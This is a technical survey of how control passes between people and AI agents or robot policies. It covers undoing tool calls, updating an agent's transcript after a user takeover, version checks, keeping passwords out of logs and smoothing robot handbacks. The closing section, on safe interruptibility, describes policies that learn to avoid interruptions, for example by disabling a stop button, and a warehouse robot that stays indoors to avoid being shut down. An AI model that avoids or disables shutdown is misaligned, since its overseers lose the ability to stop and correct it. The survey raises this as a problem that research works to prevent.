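Tools also need an undo that the agent's software can find. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a system that logs all tool calls and can compensate for them later, starting with the steps that depend on others. A tool's description can name the tool that undoes its action, so the entry for booking a flight would point to the one for cancelling it. The software must then give the cancellation tool the right details, such as the booking reference.

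In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system succeeded in two of three runs, while an ordinary agent failed every time. With the stronger GPT-5.4, the system failed all three runs. In most of these experiments, a language model had to work out which tool undid which, and this may explain some of the failures.

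If the system can't find an undo for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This default is dangerous because the tools with no undo include those that do permanent damage. The Model Context Protocol more safely assumes that an unlabelled tool may be destructive, but it currently has no label for naming a tool's undo. Support for undoing work is still rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

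An undo can fail halfway. Microsoft recommends recording its progress, making each step safe to repeat, and alerting a person if repeated attempts fail. It also suggests leaving important decisions to the customer. If a hotel is full, for example, she may prefer to book another one rather than cancel her flights. The traveller's agent should likewise tell her that moving the flight home will cost €50 plus any difference in fare, and wait for her answer before cancelling anything.

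## Handing the task back to the agent

Suppose the traveller takes over the browser, moves her flight home from Thursday to Friday and hands the browser back. The agent's transcript still ends with a Thursday ticket, and its plan still has three hotel nights. A PI controller avoids this problem by tracking, which means that while the operator sets the valve by hand, the controller keeps adjusting its integral term to match the valve's position. An agent needs the same kind of update, but its memory is text, so the update has to be text too.

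Agents often miss such changes if nobody points them out. In *STT-Arena* (2026), a test of tool-using models in changing conditions, one of the main failures was continuing with the old plan after the situation had changed. The models called the same tools with similar inputs instead of checking first. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes a coding agent that reads in a shop's settings that orders of 100 or more ship free. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that the order doesn't qualify. The old setting is still in its transcript, and nothing marks it as out of date.

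### Recording, telling and looking again

The agent can learn what the user changed in three ways. The software can record what the user does, the user can explain her changes, or the agent can look at the task again and compare it with what it remembers.

| Method | What the agent learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record her actions | She chose a Friday flight and confirmed it | Her reason, and anything she did by phone |
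| Ask her | Her meeting runs a day longer, so she moved the flight and needs a fourth night | Whatever she forgets to mention |
| Look again | The airline's page now shows Friday | Who changed it and why, and changes on pages it doesn't open |

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) is a browser extension that records what the user does when she takes over from the agent. Guo and colleagues later used it to collect CowCorpus. The agent highlights the part of the page it plans to use, explains why, and waits up to five seconds before going ahead. If the user rejects or pauses the step, the extension starts recording her clicks, typing and scrolling. GPT-4o then removes any irrelevant events and rewrites the recording in the agent's own action format, such as `click(elem)` or `type(elem, text)`, with a short description. When she presses resume, the agent continues from a single history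 of its actions and hers.

In a case study from early 2025, three of the researchers used CowPilot for 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. Working with a GPT-4o agent, they completed 95% of the tasks, compared with 48% for the agent alone and 89% for the people alone. They performed only 15.2% of the steps, about 1.1 per task, compared with 9.9 when working alone. This is promising, but the six-point lead over people alone amounts to one or two tasks, and the users had built the system themselves. They also didn't test the agent resuming without the recording, so it is unclear how much the recording helped. With a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, people did nearly half of the steps.

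Bytebot, an agent that operates a whole desktop, also logs the user's actions in the agent's format. The log doesn't include the user's reasons, so Bytebot's *Takeover Mode* advises users to explain in the chat what they are doing and why, and to ask the agent afterwards what it has learned.

An explanation from the user takes a few seconds and can cover things that happened away from the screen. But people with high handback rates, who make small corrections and return control, would have to write an explanation every time, and they will sometimes forget.

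How the software enters the correction in the transcript also matters. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) used tasks in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square. They paused 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, then edited the transcript and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They scored the model on the share of the next two or three unfinished squares it got right.

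A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, the researchers rewrote the transcript as if the agent had entered the correct value, although the grid still contained the wrong one. The score fell to 44%, from 50% for the transcript without the correction. Besides being true, the note differed from the rewritten transcript in that it came as a message from the user, which models may take more seriously.

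A second experiment, in simulated apps, supports the same conclusion. The researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then varied whether the change was still there and whether the transcript reported success or failure. Reporting success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28% when the change was missing, but raised it from 38% to 49% when the change was there.

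If a traveller moves her flight to Friday herself, her software should add the change to the transcript and keep the record of the agent buying a Thursday ticket. If she has only told the agent that the flight should be on Friday, the transcript must show the change as work still to do.

An agent that looks at the screen again can catch changes nobody recorded or mentioned, including those made by a colleague. But if it only compares the screen before and after, it can't tell why something changed. The first design agent that Son and colleagues built had this problem, and it sometimes undid the designers' edits.

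The agent also has to know that it should look. Liu and colleagues tested this with 40 questions about files in a folder. While an agent worked on each question, the software let it read a file containing an altered fact, then immediately restored the original. An agent that relied on what it had read would probably answer wrongly. Claude Sonnet 5 got these results:

| What the software did after the change | Correct answers out of 40 | Tokens used |
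|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 590,000 |
| Named the changed file | 26 | 610,000 |
| Made the agent look at the exact changes | 36 | 1,079,000 |
| Corrected or removed the old text in the transcript | 40 | 503,000 |

Two other models showed the same order. An alert that a file has changed isn't enough, because the agent may carry on without opening the file. Concord, the researchers' own system, did best. It patches small changes into the text the agent has already read, and for larger ones it removes the old text and makes the agent read the file again. The test covered only simple questions, and all the changes came through a tool that Concord was monitoring. To detect edits a user makes in another program, Concord would have to monitor the file system too.

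This kind of correction works better for things the agent has read than for things it has done. Suppose the coding agent had already charged a customer for delivery because the threshold was 100. If the software replaced 100 with 50 throughout the transcript, the charge would look like an unexplained mistake. Adding the new threshold and the time it changed would be better.

### How much to tell the agent

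*Handoff Debt* offers the closest comparison of the three methods, although its tasks passed from one coding agent to another. Giving three successor models the predecessor's full trace as well as the files cut the median number of actions and observations they needed by 57% to 59%. Written notes cut it by 20% to 46%. The effect on success was smaller. A Qwen model solved 46.4% of the tasks with the files alone, 51.4% with summary notes and 52.5% with the full trace. The trace made its first prompt about nine times as long as the notes did.

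Unlike these successors, an agent that gets its own task back remembers the earlier work. This saves it some effort, but the plan it remembers may now be wrong.

The remaining work can also be hard to identify. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. By the time another model takes over, the invoice is paid and the receipt is in a file. A model that looked only at the request might pay a second invoice, and one that looked only at the files wouldn't know to send the receipt. The new model needs the request, the record and the current state.

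A plain statement of the current position seems to help most models. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave models different accounts of half-finished work and checked whether they continued correctly. On 739 artificial tasks, GPT-5.4 met every requirement 42.8% of the time with a prose summary and 52.1% with a structured list of facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work. It reached 57.9% with the full history and 85.3% when given the expected state directly. Much of the difficulty is therefore in working out the current state from the history. For the Lisbon trip, the update might read "flight home: Friday, paid; hotel: three nights, needs four".

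An agent may repeat a completed step even when the record is correct. In 19 of the tasks, the structured list clearly showed that an address change was complete. Six models worked on each task, and in 2 of the 114 runs the model changed the address again. Repeating an address change does no harm, but repeating a payment would be a problem, so software outside the model should still block duplicates.

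### Keeping passwords out of the record

People often take over to enter a password or card number, which a complete recording would capture. CowPilot's format for typing actions includes the typed text, and Bytebot takes a screenshot for every action during a takeover. Bytebot warns users not to enter anything they don't want captured, and provides a separate desktop tab for logging in, where it records nothing.

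OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT agent took no screenshots during a takeover, so it missed any changes the user made to bookings. OpenAI said that if the agent failed to resume, it might have to set up the run again or ask the user to take over a second time.

In July 2026, OpenAI didn't let the cloud browser that replaced it accept passwords, and a task stopped when a website required signing in. The browser now pauses and shows a secure sign-in form. According to OpenAI's current help page, the username and password go directly to the remote browser, the model can't see them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them. Once the user signs in, the agent continues in that session.

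OpenAI doesn't state on that page whether it records what a user does when she takes over the whole cloud browser, or what information the agent gets when she finishes. A user who changes a booking this way should therefore tell the agent about the change.

The sign-in form is a good solution because it keeps passwords and card numbers separate, so the software can record the rest of the takeover. When the user has to enter a secret such as a card number on an ordinary page, the software could record that she filled it in but leave out the digits, because the agent only needs to know that she has paid for the hotel.

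Hiding the password doesn't limit what the agent can do once it is signed in. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* quotes OpenAI's warning that the older agent could work directly with data on sites the user had logged it into during a takeover. The login stays active in the cloud browser until the session expires or the user clears it, so an agent that got access for one hotel booking may still have it for the next task.

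### Resuming from a saved state

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's controller state. It lets the agent continue after a long pause or a crash, but it also restores outdated information from before the takeover. The software should therefore load the checkpoint and add the user's changes before the model chooses its next action. Zhang and Yang found in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) that clearing the transcript is not enough if the software keeps the model's cached internal state.

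Resuming can also repeat work. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, developers divide a task into steps called nodes. LangChain's *Interrupts*, part of the framework's documentation, explains that when a node pauses to ask a person a question, LangGraph saves the state and waits as long as necessary. When the answer arrives, LangGraph runs the whole node again from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where it stopped.

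Suppose a node reserves a hotel room and then asks the traveller to approve the price. When she answers, the node starts again and reserves a second room, even though resuming is supposed to repeat nothing. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the question or in a separate node, or else make them safe to repeat.

A less obvious danger is that LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. If a node asks for a name, an age and a city, but skips the age when it runs again, it will use the user's answer about age as the city. A takeover could cause this if the user's changes affect which questions the node asks. LangChain tells developers to keep the questions in the same order.

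Handback is another reason to make actions safe to repeat, because the user may already have done the agent's next step. If the traveller has added the fourth hotel night herself and the agent then carries out "add one night", she ends up with five. If the step is instead "set the check-out date to Friday", she still has four, however many times she or the agent does it.

When a tool offers only actions that are risky to repeat, the software can check whether the intended result is already there. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a program that does this when a tool reports an error or times out, since the action may have worked anyway. The same check would be useful for the first step after a takeover.

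### Pausing without an open connection

A tool may itself need an answer from a person before it can finish. Under earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol, the program providing the tool often kept a connection open while it waited, with the half-finished work in its memory. Caldeira (2026) explains in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* that this was fragile because the answer had to reach the same copy of the program, and a restart or connection timeout could lose the work before the person answered.

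The version of 28 July 2026 changes the procedure:

1. The agent's software calls a tool, for example to delete old tables from a database.
2. The tool replies that it needs input. It sends its questions and a *request state*, a block of data from which it can later continue, and closes the connection.
3. The person answers, after a few seconds or a few minutes.
4. The agent's software makes the same call again, with the answers and the unchanged request state. Any copy of the tool's program that can verify the request state can now finish the job.

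This isn't optional. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires tools to ask for input this way and no longer supports the old method.

Caldeira recommends that the tool sign the request state, give it an expiry time, and tie it to the details of the action. In his demonstration, a request state expires after five minutes and works only for the database and script that the person saw. For the Lisbon trip, tying the state to the booking details would prevent an approval for three hotel nights from authorising four. A traveller at lunch would probably miss a five-minute limit, and the tool would have to ask her again.

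A valid signature doesn't show that the database is unchanged. If a colleague has added data to one of the old tables since the question appeared, the approval may still be valid even though the deletion may now be a mistake. Preventing this requires a version check.

### A function with a new name

Suppose an agent is adding gift wrapping to an online shop's code. It has read `pricing.py`, which defines the function `calc_total`, and `checkout.py`, which calls it twice. It has prepared a new version of `checkout.py` with a third call. Before the agent saves this version, the user takes over, renames the function `order_total`, updates both existing calls and hands the task back.

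If the agent now saves its prepared version, it overwrites the user's corrections, and the checkout stops working because all three calls use a name that no longer exists. The agent may notice the error and "fix" it by changing the function's name back.

A *version check* prevents the agent from overwriting the user's edits. When the agent reads a file, the software stores a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents. When the agent tries to save the file, the software calculates the current file's hash and blocks the save if it differs from the stored one. The check and the save have to be a single operation, or the agent could overwrite an edit the user made between them.

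Before the agent saves `checkout.py`, the software also has to check `pricing.py`, because the agent's plan depends on it. If `checkout.py` had contained no calls to the function, the user wouldn't have needed to edit it. Its hash would still match, so the agent could save a new line with the function's old name. Concord keeps the information needed for this check, since it links each piece of text in the transcript to the file and lines it came from. It can also ignore edits to lines the agent never read.

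With these parts in place, the handback could go as follows:

1. The software compares the hashes and finds that both files have changed.
2. It marks the agent's old copies and its prepared version of `checkout.py` as out of date.
3. It adds an entry to the transcript that the user renamed `calc_total` to `order_total` and corrected the existing calls.
4. The user can add her reason, for example that all new code should follow the same naming style.
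5. The agent reads both files again and prepares its change with the new name.
6. The software checks the hashes of both files once more as the agent saves.

The agent should then search the project for `calc_total` and run the tests, in case the user missed a call in another file.

If a booking website doesn't offer a version number that the agent can check, the agent should reopen the booking just before changing it and compare the dates and price with those in its transcript. If they differ and nothing explains why, the agent should ask the user, who may have changed them on purpose.

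## Building learned policies that can take over from a human smoothly

When a user reschedules a flight, her booking agent's software can record the change in the transcript, but most robots have no transcript. A robot's policy is often a neural network that turns camera images and joint angles into motor commands. Its memory, if it has one, is a list of numbers that nobody can sensibly edit by hand.

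Suppose a robot arm is hanging a mug on a rack. The operator sees that the handle will miss the peg, so she takes over by remote control, turns the mug and hands back control. The policy then has to account for her correction in its memory, start with a command that continues from the arm's current position and speed, and hang the mug from wherever she left it. A policy is *transfer-compatible* if it can do all this and doesn't learn to seek or avoid interruptions.

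### Bringing the policy's memory up to date

A *recurrent network* is a neural network that carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them with each new measurement. A digital PID controller is exactly such a network, as Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, show. (They describe this as a classical fact, not a discovery.) Its memory holds the running sum of the error, $S$, and the last error:

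$$\begin{pmatrix} S_t \\ e_t \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} S_{t-1} \\ e_{t-1} \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \Delta \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} e_t,$$

where $\Delta$ is the time between updates. The output is a weighted sum of this memory and the present error. For the heated tank's PI controller, with one update per second, it is

$$u_t = 0.04\,S_{t-1} + 2.04\,e_t.$$

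Setting the integral term to 30 before switching the tank to automatic is the same as setting $S$ to 750. Resetting the integrator here means resetting a network's memory.

Larger networks have no such formula. An *LSTM*, a common kind of recurrent network, may carry hundreds of numbers, and training determines what each one does. None of them has to correspond to $S$. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues prove that a standard LSTM can't reproduce an integral exactly over unlimited time, because its output is bounded. It can only learn to approximate the integral over the lengths of time it was trained on.

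A designer can keep the integral outside the network by adding the network's output to that of a PID controller, an arrangement Félix-Arredondo and colleagues also study. If the network contributes 3 points to the valve opening, the software can set the integral term to 27 instead of 30 to keep the total at 40%. This extension of their design works as long as the network's contribution doesn't depend on the integral. It suits a valve much better than a robot that works from camera images, because a PID controller could do very little of the robot's job.

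The more general method is to run the network over the recent record. While the operator steers, the software keeps giving the network the images and joint angles, together with her commands, and ignores the commands the network produces:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a^{\text{exec}}_{t-1}).$$

Here $h$ is the network's memory, $o_t$ is the latest observation, and $a^{\text{exec}}_{t-1}$ is the last command the robot actually carried out. This does the same job as tracking in a PI controller. If the network was switched off during the takeover, the software can replay a recording through it before the handback. The network needs the last command as an input, though, because otherwise it can detect the operator's actions only through their effects.

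The risk is that the network may have processed only its own smooth attempts in training, whereas an operator might pause for three seconds to think and then approach the rack from the other side. Nobody can be sure what memory the network will form from such a record.

*BAT* (Baek, Kim and Ha, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a humanoid robot that switches between two learned controllers, one more precise and one more agile. A history produced by one controller may be unlike anything in the other's training, which can make the robot unstable. The software therefore clears the incoming controller's history at each switch and fills in its "previous action" from the robot's current posture. This is reasonable for balance, which depends mostly on the last few moments, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that has to remember which drawers it has already searched.

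A policy can also be trained on histories that include human actions. In *Robots that Collaborate* (2026), a person corrects one of two robots working as a pair, and the software stores each correction with the robot's recent history. The researchers then fine-tune the policy on 24 of these correction runs and its 56 original demonstrations. During a longer correction, the stored history presumably includes the person's earlier actions, so the policy gets some practice with histories that mix human actions with its own.

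Other robot policies avoid the problem by keeping almost no memory. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), a system for correcting robots as they work, uses a single-arm policy that receives only the last two observations, a thirtieth of a second apart, so little in its memory can be out of date. But the robot also has a queue of planned movements, and a plan from before the takeover would be wrong afterwards. The software therefore deletes the queue both when the operator takes over and when she lets go, and the arm holds still until a new plan arrives. In *HELP* (2026), where people control a fleet of robots through virtual-reality headsets, the software also deletes old actions at a takeover, and the robot then stands by until the operator's signal is synchronized.

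### Continuing the motion already under way

The queued plans cause a problem even without a human. Many robots now use *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn images and a written instruction into movements. These models are too slow to compute each command separately, so they output a block of future commands, called an *action chunk*. π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, produces 50 commands at a time, enough for one second.

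While the robot carries out one block, the model computes the next. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, explain why the robot's motion can be rough when it changes blocks. Suppose the old block moves the arm over an obstacle and the new one moves it underneath. Both are good plans, but switching halfway makes the arm jerk, and averaging them may steer it into the obstacle.

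Their method, *real-time chunking*, makes the new block fit the old one. In their main setup, computing a block takes about as long as six commands, so the first six commands of the new block will be out of date when it arrives. The software fixes these to the old block's values and has the model fill in the rest, much as an image program fills in a missing part of a photograph. The model builds a block by refining random numbers in five steps, and at each step the software pulls the draft towards the old block with the weights

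$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s \\ 0 & i \ge H-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1},$$

where $i$ counts the commands from 0, $H$ is the length of the block, $d$ is the delay, and $s$ is how many commands the robot has carried out since the previous computation began. With $H = 50$, $d = 6$ and $s = 25$, the first six commands have a weight of 1, the seventh 0.88 and the sixteenth 0.19. The last 25 are free, so the model can still react to what has changed.

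Black and colleagues tested this on six tasks with a two-armed robot, such as striking a match and plugging in a network cable. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay didn't make their method worse. A robot that paused between blocks got steadily slower as the delay grew, and averaging the blocks shook the arms so much that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

All these joins were between blocks from the same policy. To use the method for a handback, the software would have to treat the operator's motion as the old block, but it would have no commands from her for the next six steps. It could hold the arm still for those 120 milliseconds and fix the first six commands to that position. This works if the arm was nearly at rest, but if she let go in the middle of a swing, stopping the arm would cause a bump.

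Later work has improved the joins between blocks but has not addressed this case. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that blocks can clash even when the robot pauses to compute, and that computing during the motion makes the clash worse. *DiscreteRTC* (2026) applies the idea to policies already trained to fill in masked parts of an action sequence, which makes them well suited to completing a partly fixed block. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) measures the gap between the last command of one block and the first new command of the next. The same measurement would work for a handback if the operator's last command replaced the old block's.

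A simpler remedy works with any policy that outputs target positions. When the humanoid in BAT changes controller, the software calculates the offset between the robot's present joint angles and the new controller's first targets. It adds this offset to the targets and lets it fade according to

$$\ddot e + 2\sqrt{k}\,\dot e + k\,e = 0.$$

The constant $k$ sets the speed, and the factor $2\sqrt{k}$ makes the offset shrink as fast as possible without overshooting. Suppose an elbow is at 30 degrees and the new controller calls for 50. The first command is still 30. If $\sqrt{k}$ is 10 per second and the offset starts from rest, it shrinks from 20 degrees to 4 in 0.3 seconds. Unlike the lag from a low-pass filter, this correction disappears. Baek and colleagues don't report how the robot performs without the correction, so we don't know how much it contributed to their results.

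*Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) is one of the few papers to directly compare ways for a learned policy to take over from a human. It tested a driving policy that took control instantly, by averaging its commands with the person's, or by gradually reshaping the person's commands into ones the policy would produce. In simulation, the instant switch was nearly as safe as the gradual method. A smooth change in commands may therefore matter less for avoiding accidents than for comfort, at least in that test.

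### Why a smooth policy can still jump

Researchers had already tried to make learned policies smooth in themselves. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a policy improves by trial and error according to a reward, often produces controllers that flip rapidly between extremes. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, added two penalties to the training objective $J$:

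$$J_{\text{smooth}} = J - \lambda_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t)\rVert.$$

A method called CAPS penalizes the policy $\pi$ if its commands change a lot from one moment to the next, or if they differ between the state $s_t$ and a slightly altered copy $\bar s_t$. The weights $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ set the strength of these penalties. On a real drone, CAPS cut power use by almost 80% compared with an earlier learned controller. It slightly lowered the reward on some simulated tasks because the policies reached their goals more slowly.

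Neither penalty involves the operator's last command. A very smooth policy might set the tank's valve to 10% in every state near the current one, but if the operator has been holding it at 40%, the valve still jumps 30 percentage points at the handback. To prevent this, training would have to include handbacks from a human and penalize the difference between the policy's command and the last command carried out, whether the human or the policy gave it.

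### Lining up the operator's controls

The same jump can occur when the human takes over. Many operators steer a robot with a *leader arm*, a small copy of the robot's arm that they move by hand while the robot follows. If the leader is lying on the table when the operator takes over, the robot's arm swings towards the table.

In I3L, motors keep the leader arm in the pose that the policy is commanding, so it is already in the right place when the operator takes over. Copper tape on the grip detects her hand. The motors then stop holding the pose and only support the arm's weight, and the robot follows her movements. On the larger, two-armed robot, the software also blends from the policy's commands to hers over two seconds. When she lets go, the software waits 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, depending on the robot, before handing control back, in case her hand only slipped briefly. The parts for each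 of the two-armed robot's leader arms cost about $1,250.

This is tracking with the roles reversed, since the human is now idle and the software keeps her controls consistent with the robot. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a desktop device with force feedback that moves along with the robot, so the operator can feel the arm's position before she takes over and has room to move in the direction she needs.

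Motors in a leader arm can't line up the operator's own fingers. When she controls a robot hand through a sensor glove, the robot may be gripping a drill while her hand is open. Copying her pose would open the robot's hand and drop the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call this a "gesture jump" and avoid it by copying only her movement since the takeover at time $t_0$:

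$$v^{\text{robot}}(t) - v^{\text{robot}}(t_0) \approx v^{\text{human}}(t) - v^{\text{human}}(t_0).$$

Each $v$ is the vector from the wrist to a fingertip, scaled to the robot's hand. At $t_0$ both sides are zero, so the robot's fingers stay where they are until hers move. The software finds joint angles that come close to satisfying this rule for all five fingers without collisions or sudden movements. When she pinches, it changes the rule so that the fingertips meet.

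The method reduced the jump at takeover by 99.8% and failed grasps by 87.5% compared with switching directly to the glove. *EgoWild2Dex* (2026) uses the same principle, adding only the operator's finger movement after takeover to the robot's last command. But her hand and the robot's no longer match, so if her fist was nearly closed when she took over, she may not be able to tighten the robot's grip much further.

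### Training on human corrections

A well-aligned takeover lets the operator fix a mistake without causing another. The software can then record the correction and train the policy on it, which also helps the policy handle states that its earlier training didn't cover.

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy human demonstrations. Good demonstrations contain few mistakes, so the policy learns little about recovering from them. A small error moves the arm to a slightly unfamiliar position, where the policy is more likely to make another, larger error.

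Ai and colleagues trace the usual remedy to DAgger (2011). The learned policy runs, an expert provides the right action for each state it reaches, and training continues on the enlarged data. In HG-DAgger, a 2019 version, the human decides when to take over. SIRIUS (2023) gives human corrections extra weight in training, and HIL-SERL (2024) and RECAP (2025) combine corrections with reinforcement learning. According to *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), earlier systems for robot arms hadn't combined a seamless takeover with recording the correction for retraining. RoboCopilot and HACTS (both 2025) keep the operator's device synchronized with the robot while the policy is in control.

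I3L puts these parts together and provides the most thorough test of them. Ai and colleagues started with policies trained on demonstrations for eight tasks, two in simulation and six on real robots. They then either added 100 more demonstrations, or ran the policy for four rounds of 25 attempts, with an operator taking over whenever it was about to fail. After each round they retrained the policy on the original demonstrations and all the corrections so far. These are the success rates when the final policies worked alone:

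| Task | Original policy | 100 more demonstrations | 100 attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Prepare breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Box up books | 12% | 52% | 92% |
| Fetch a radio from a fridge (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Average of all eight | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |

The corrections were more useful because operators mostly made them at the steps where the policy failed. By the fourth round, operators were in control for 72% less time per attempt than in the first. That figure doesn't count the time they spent watching, which they still had to do throughout. In the two simulated tasks, a person chose when to step in but a program made the corrective movements.

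Results also depended on whether the training data included the policy's own movements. HG-DAgger leaves them out and trains only on the demonstrations and the operator's corrections. It succeeded 92.8% of the time on a simulated strawberry-picking task, compared with 10.8% when the policy's own movements were included. On the fridge task, the two methods performed about equally well. The policy's own movements include its mistakes, and training on those can apparently make it much worse, so the software needs a reliable record of who was in control at each moment.

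Li and colleagues found a similar but smaller benefit with robot hands. On three long tasks, policies fine-tuned on corrections did 19% better on average than policies fine-tuned on an equal duration of ordinary remote-control data.

These results show that corrected policies need less help, but not how well they resume after help. Nobody took over in I3L's final tests. The policy did resume after every correction during training, but the success rates don't show how often it then finished the task. The operator also chooses where each correction ends. If she always leaves the mug perfectly lined up, the policy gets little practice with the awkward positions in which a tired or hurried person might leave it.

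Another approach builds changes of control into training. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, start with an existing controller that does the job adequately. At each step, either this controller or the new policy acts, with the existing controller favoured at first. The new policy gets control when its proposed action looks better than any so far in the attempt, and also at random, with a probability that rises to 1 during training. It therefore practises taking over from many states that the existing controller has left. In simulated tasks, it reached the goal more reliably throughout training than the alternatives tested. The existing controller was a program, though, and a human's habits are harder to reproduce thousands of times.

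### Preparing the state before the switch

A designer can arrange for the policy to start from a state it can handle, instead of training it to cope with every state. A controller's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it will settle into its intended behaviour. For example, a balancing controller might recover a pole leaning by 10 degrees but not one leaning by 40.

Tidd (2023), in *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain*, trained a simulated two-legged robot with a separate policy for each kind of obstacle. When training didn't ensure that the policies shared some states, the robot completed a random series of obstacles 0.7% of the time. When training did ensure this, and a network estimated the chance of success from the current state, the robot succeeded 71.4% of the time.

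Tidd then added *setup policies*, which steer the robot into a state that suits the next policy. On a difficult jump, this raised success to 82%, compared with 51.3% for the best alternative way of training a policy for the transition. *Training Transition Policies via Distribution Matching for Complex Tasks* (Byun and Perrault, 2021) describes an earlier approach. When a simulated runner is four metres from a hurdle, a *transition policy* takes control. It is trained until a second network can't distinguish its movements from the jumping policy's own run-up. A third network determines at each step whether to start the jump or wait.

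Either idea could help with a handback. After the operator lets go of the mug, a setup policy could move the arm back to a familiar position before the main policy tries again. Tidd's estimate could turn on a green light when the policy is likely to succeed from the arm's current position, and the operator could adjust the arm until the light comes on. In both studies, however, one program handed over to another, with no person involved.

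### The pendulum that never reached the switch

Waiting for a good state is risky because that state may never come. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained two policies for a pendulum hinged to a motorized cart. One swings the pendulum up from hanging, and the other balances it upright. The software switches to the balancing policy when the pendulum and cart come within set limits.

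The first swing-up policy worked in simulation, but in the laboratory it changed the motor's voltage from about −6.5 to +9.1 in 0.02 seconds and broke a wheel on the cart in less than 2 seconds. The researchers retrained with a low-pass filter on the commands and varied the simulated motor and pendulum so that the policy wouldn't depend on exact values.

Only one of the controllers they then tried on the real cart worked. It usually took 15 to 40 seconds to get the pendulum up and balanced, although in simulation it had brought the pendulum close to upright in about 2 seconds. With another controller, the pendulum swung for 200 seconds without entering the region where the software would have switched. In simulation without noise, a policy trained the same way as this failed controller had brought the pendulum close to upright in all 100 runs, also in about 2 seconds, and had earned a slightly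 higher reward than the controller that worked.

Xu and Tran first based the limits for switching on the balancing policy's region of attraction, but these limits were too strict. They widened them and made the software slower to leave balancing mode than to enter it, a form of hysteresis.

A robot that takes back control only when conditions are right therefore needs a time limit and a fallback for when it expires. In the mug example, it could tell the operator after ten seconds that it can't continue from this position, and leave her in control. Otherwise she may let go and expect the robot to continue while it is still waiting for the right conditions.

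### Which requirements have been met together

These systems cover the three requirements unevenly:

| System | Memory | First command | Unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3L | Deletes old plans; the single-arm policy keeps two observations | Holds still until a new plan arrives | Trains on four rounds of human corrections |
| *Hand-in-the-Loop* | Not the focus | Copies only the operator's movement since the takeover | Trains on human corrections |
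| BAT | Clears the history at each switch | Starts at the present posture and fades the offset | Learns when to switch between two programs |
| *Robots that Collaborate* | Stores the recent history with each correction | Not the focus | Trains on human corrections |
| Real-time chunking | Uses the rest of the old block | Fits the new block to the old one | Not the focus |
| Tidd's setup policies | Not the focus | Not the focus | Steers towards states that suit the next program |

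I3L comes closest to meeting all three with a human operator, and its high success rates on real robots show that the combination is practical for tasks of up to about two minutes. However, its single-arm policy has almost no memory to keep up to date. BAT's controllers use short histories, and its software handles both those histories and the first command, but no human takes part.

None of these systems demonstrates a policy with a long memory that resumes with its memory intact after a person interrupts it for several minutes. A household robot would need this. If its owner takes over halfway through unpacking the shopping and puts some of it away herself, the robot has to remember what it had already unpacked and also register what she did. Clearing its history would erase its memory of the unpacking, and a network that never trained on human actions might not register hers even if the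 record were replayed through it.

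## Training an agent so that being interrupted does not change its aims

Interruptions during training can teach a policy unwanted behavior, even if it resumes its motion smoothly after a takeover. If interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid them, for example by disabling the stop button. It may also learn to get into situations where it needs the operator's help, if that help increases its reward. Software can enforce a stop whatever the policy has learned, but the policy could still avoid jobs where somebody might stop it.

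*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in, although its owner set the rewards to favour the outdoor work.

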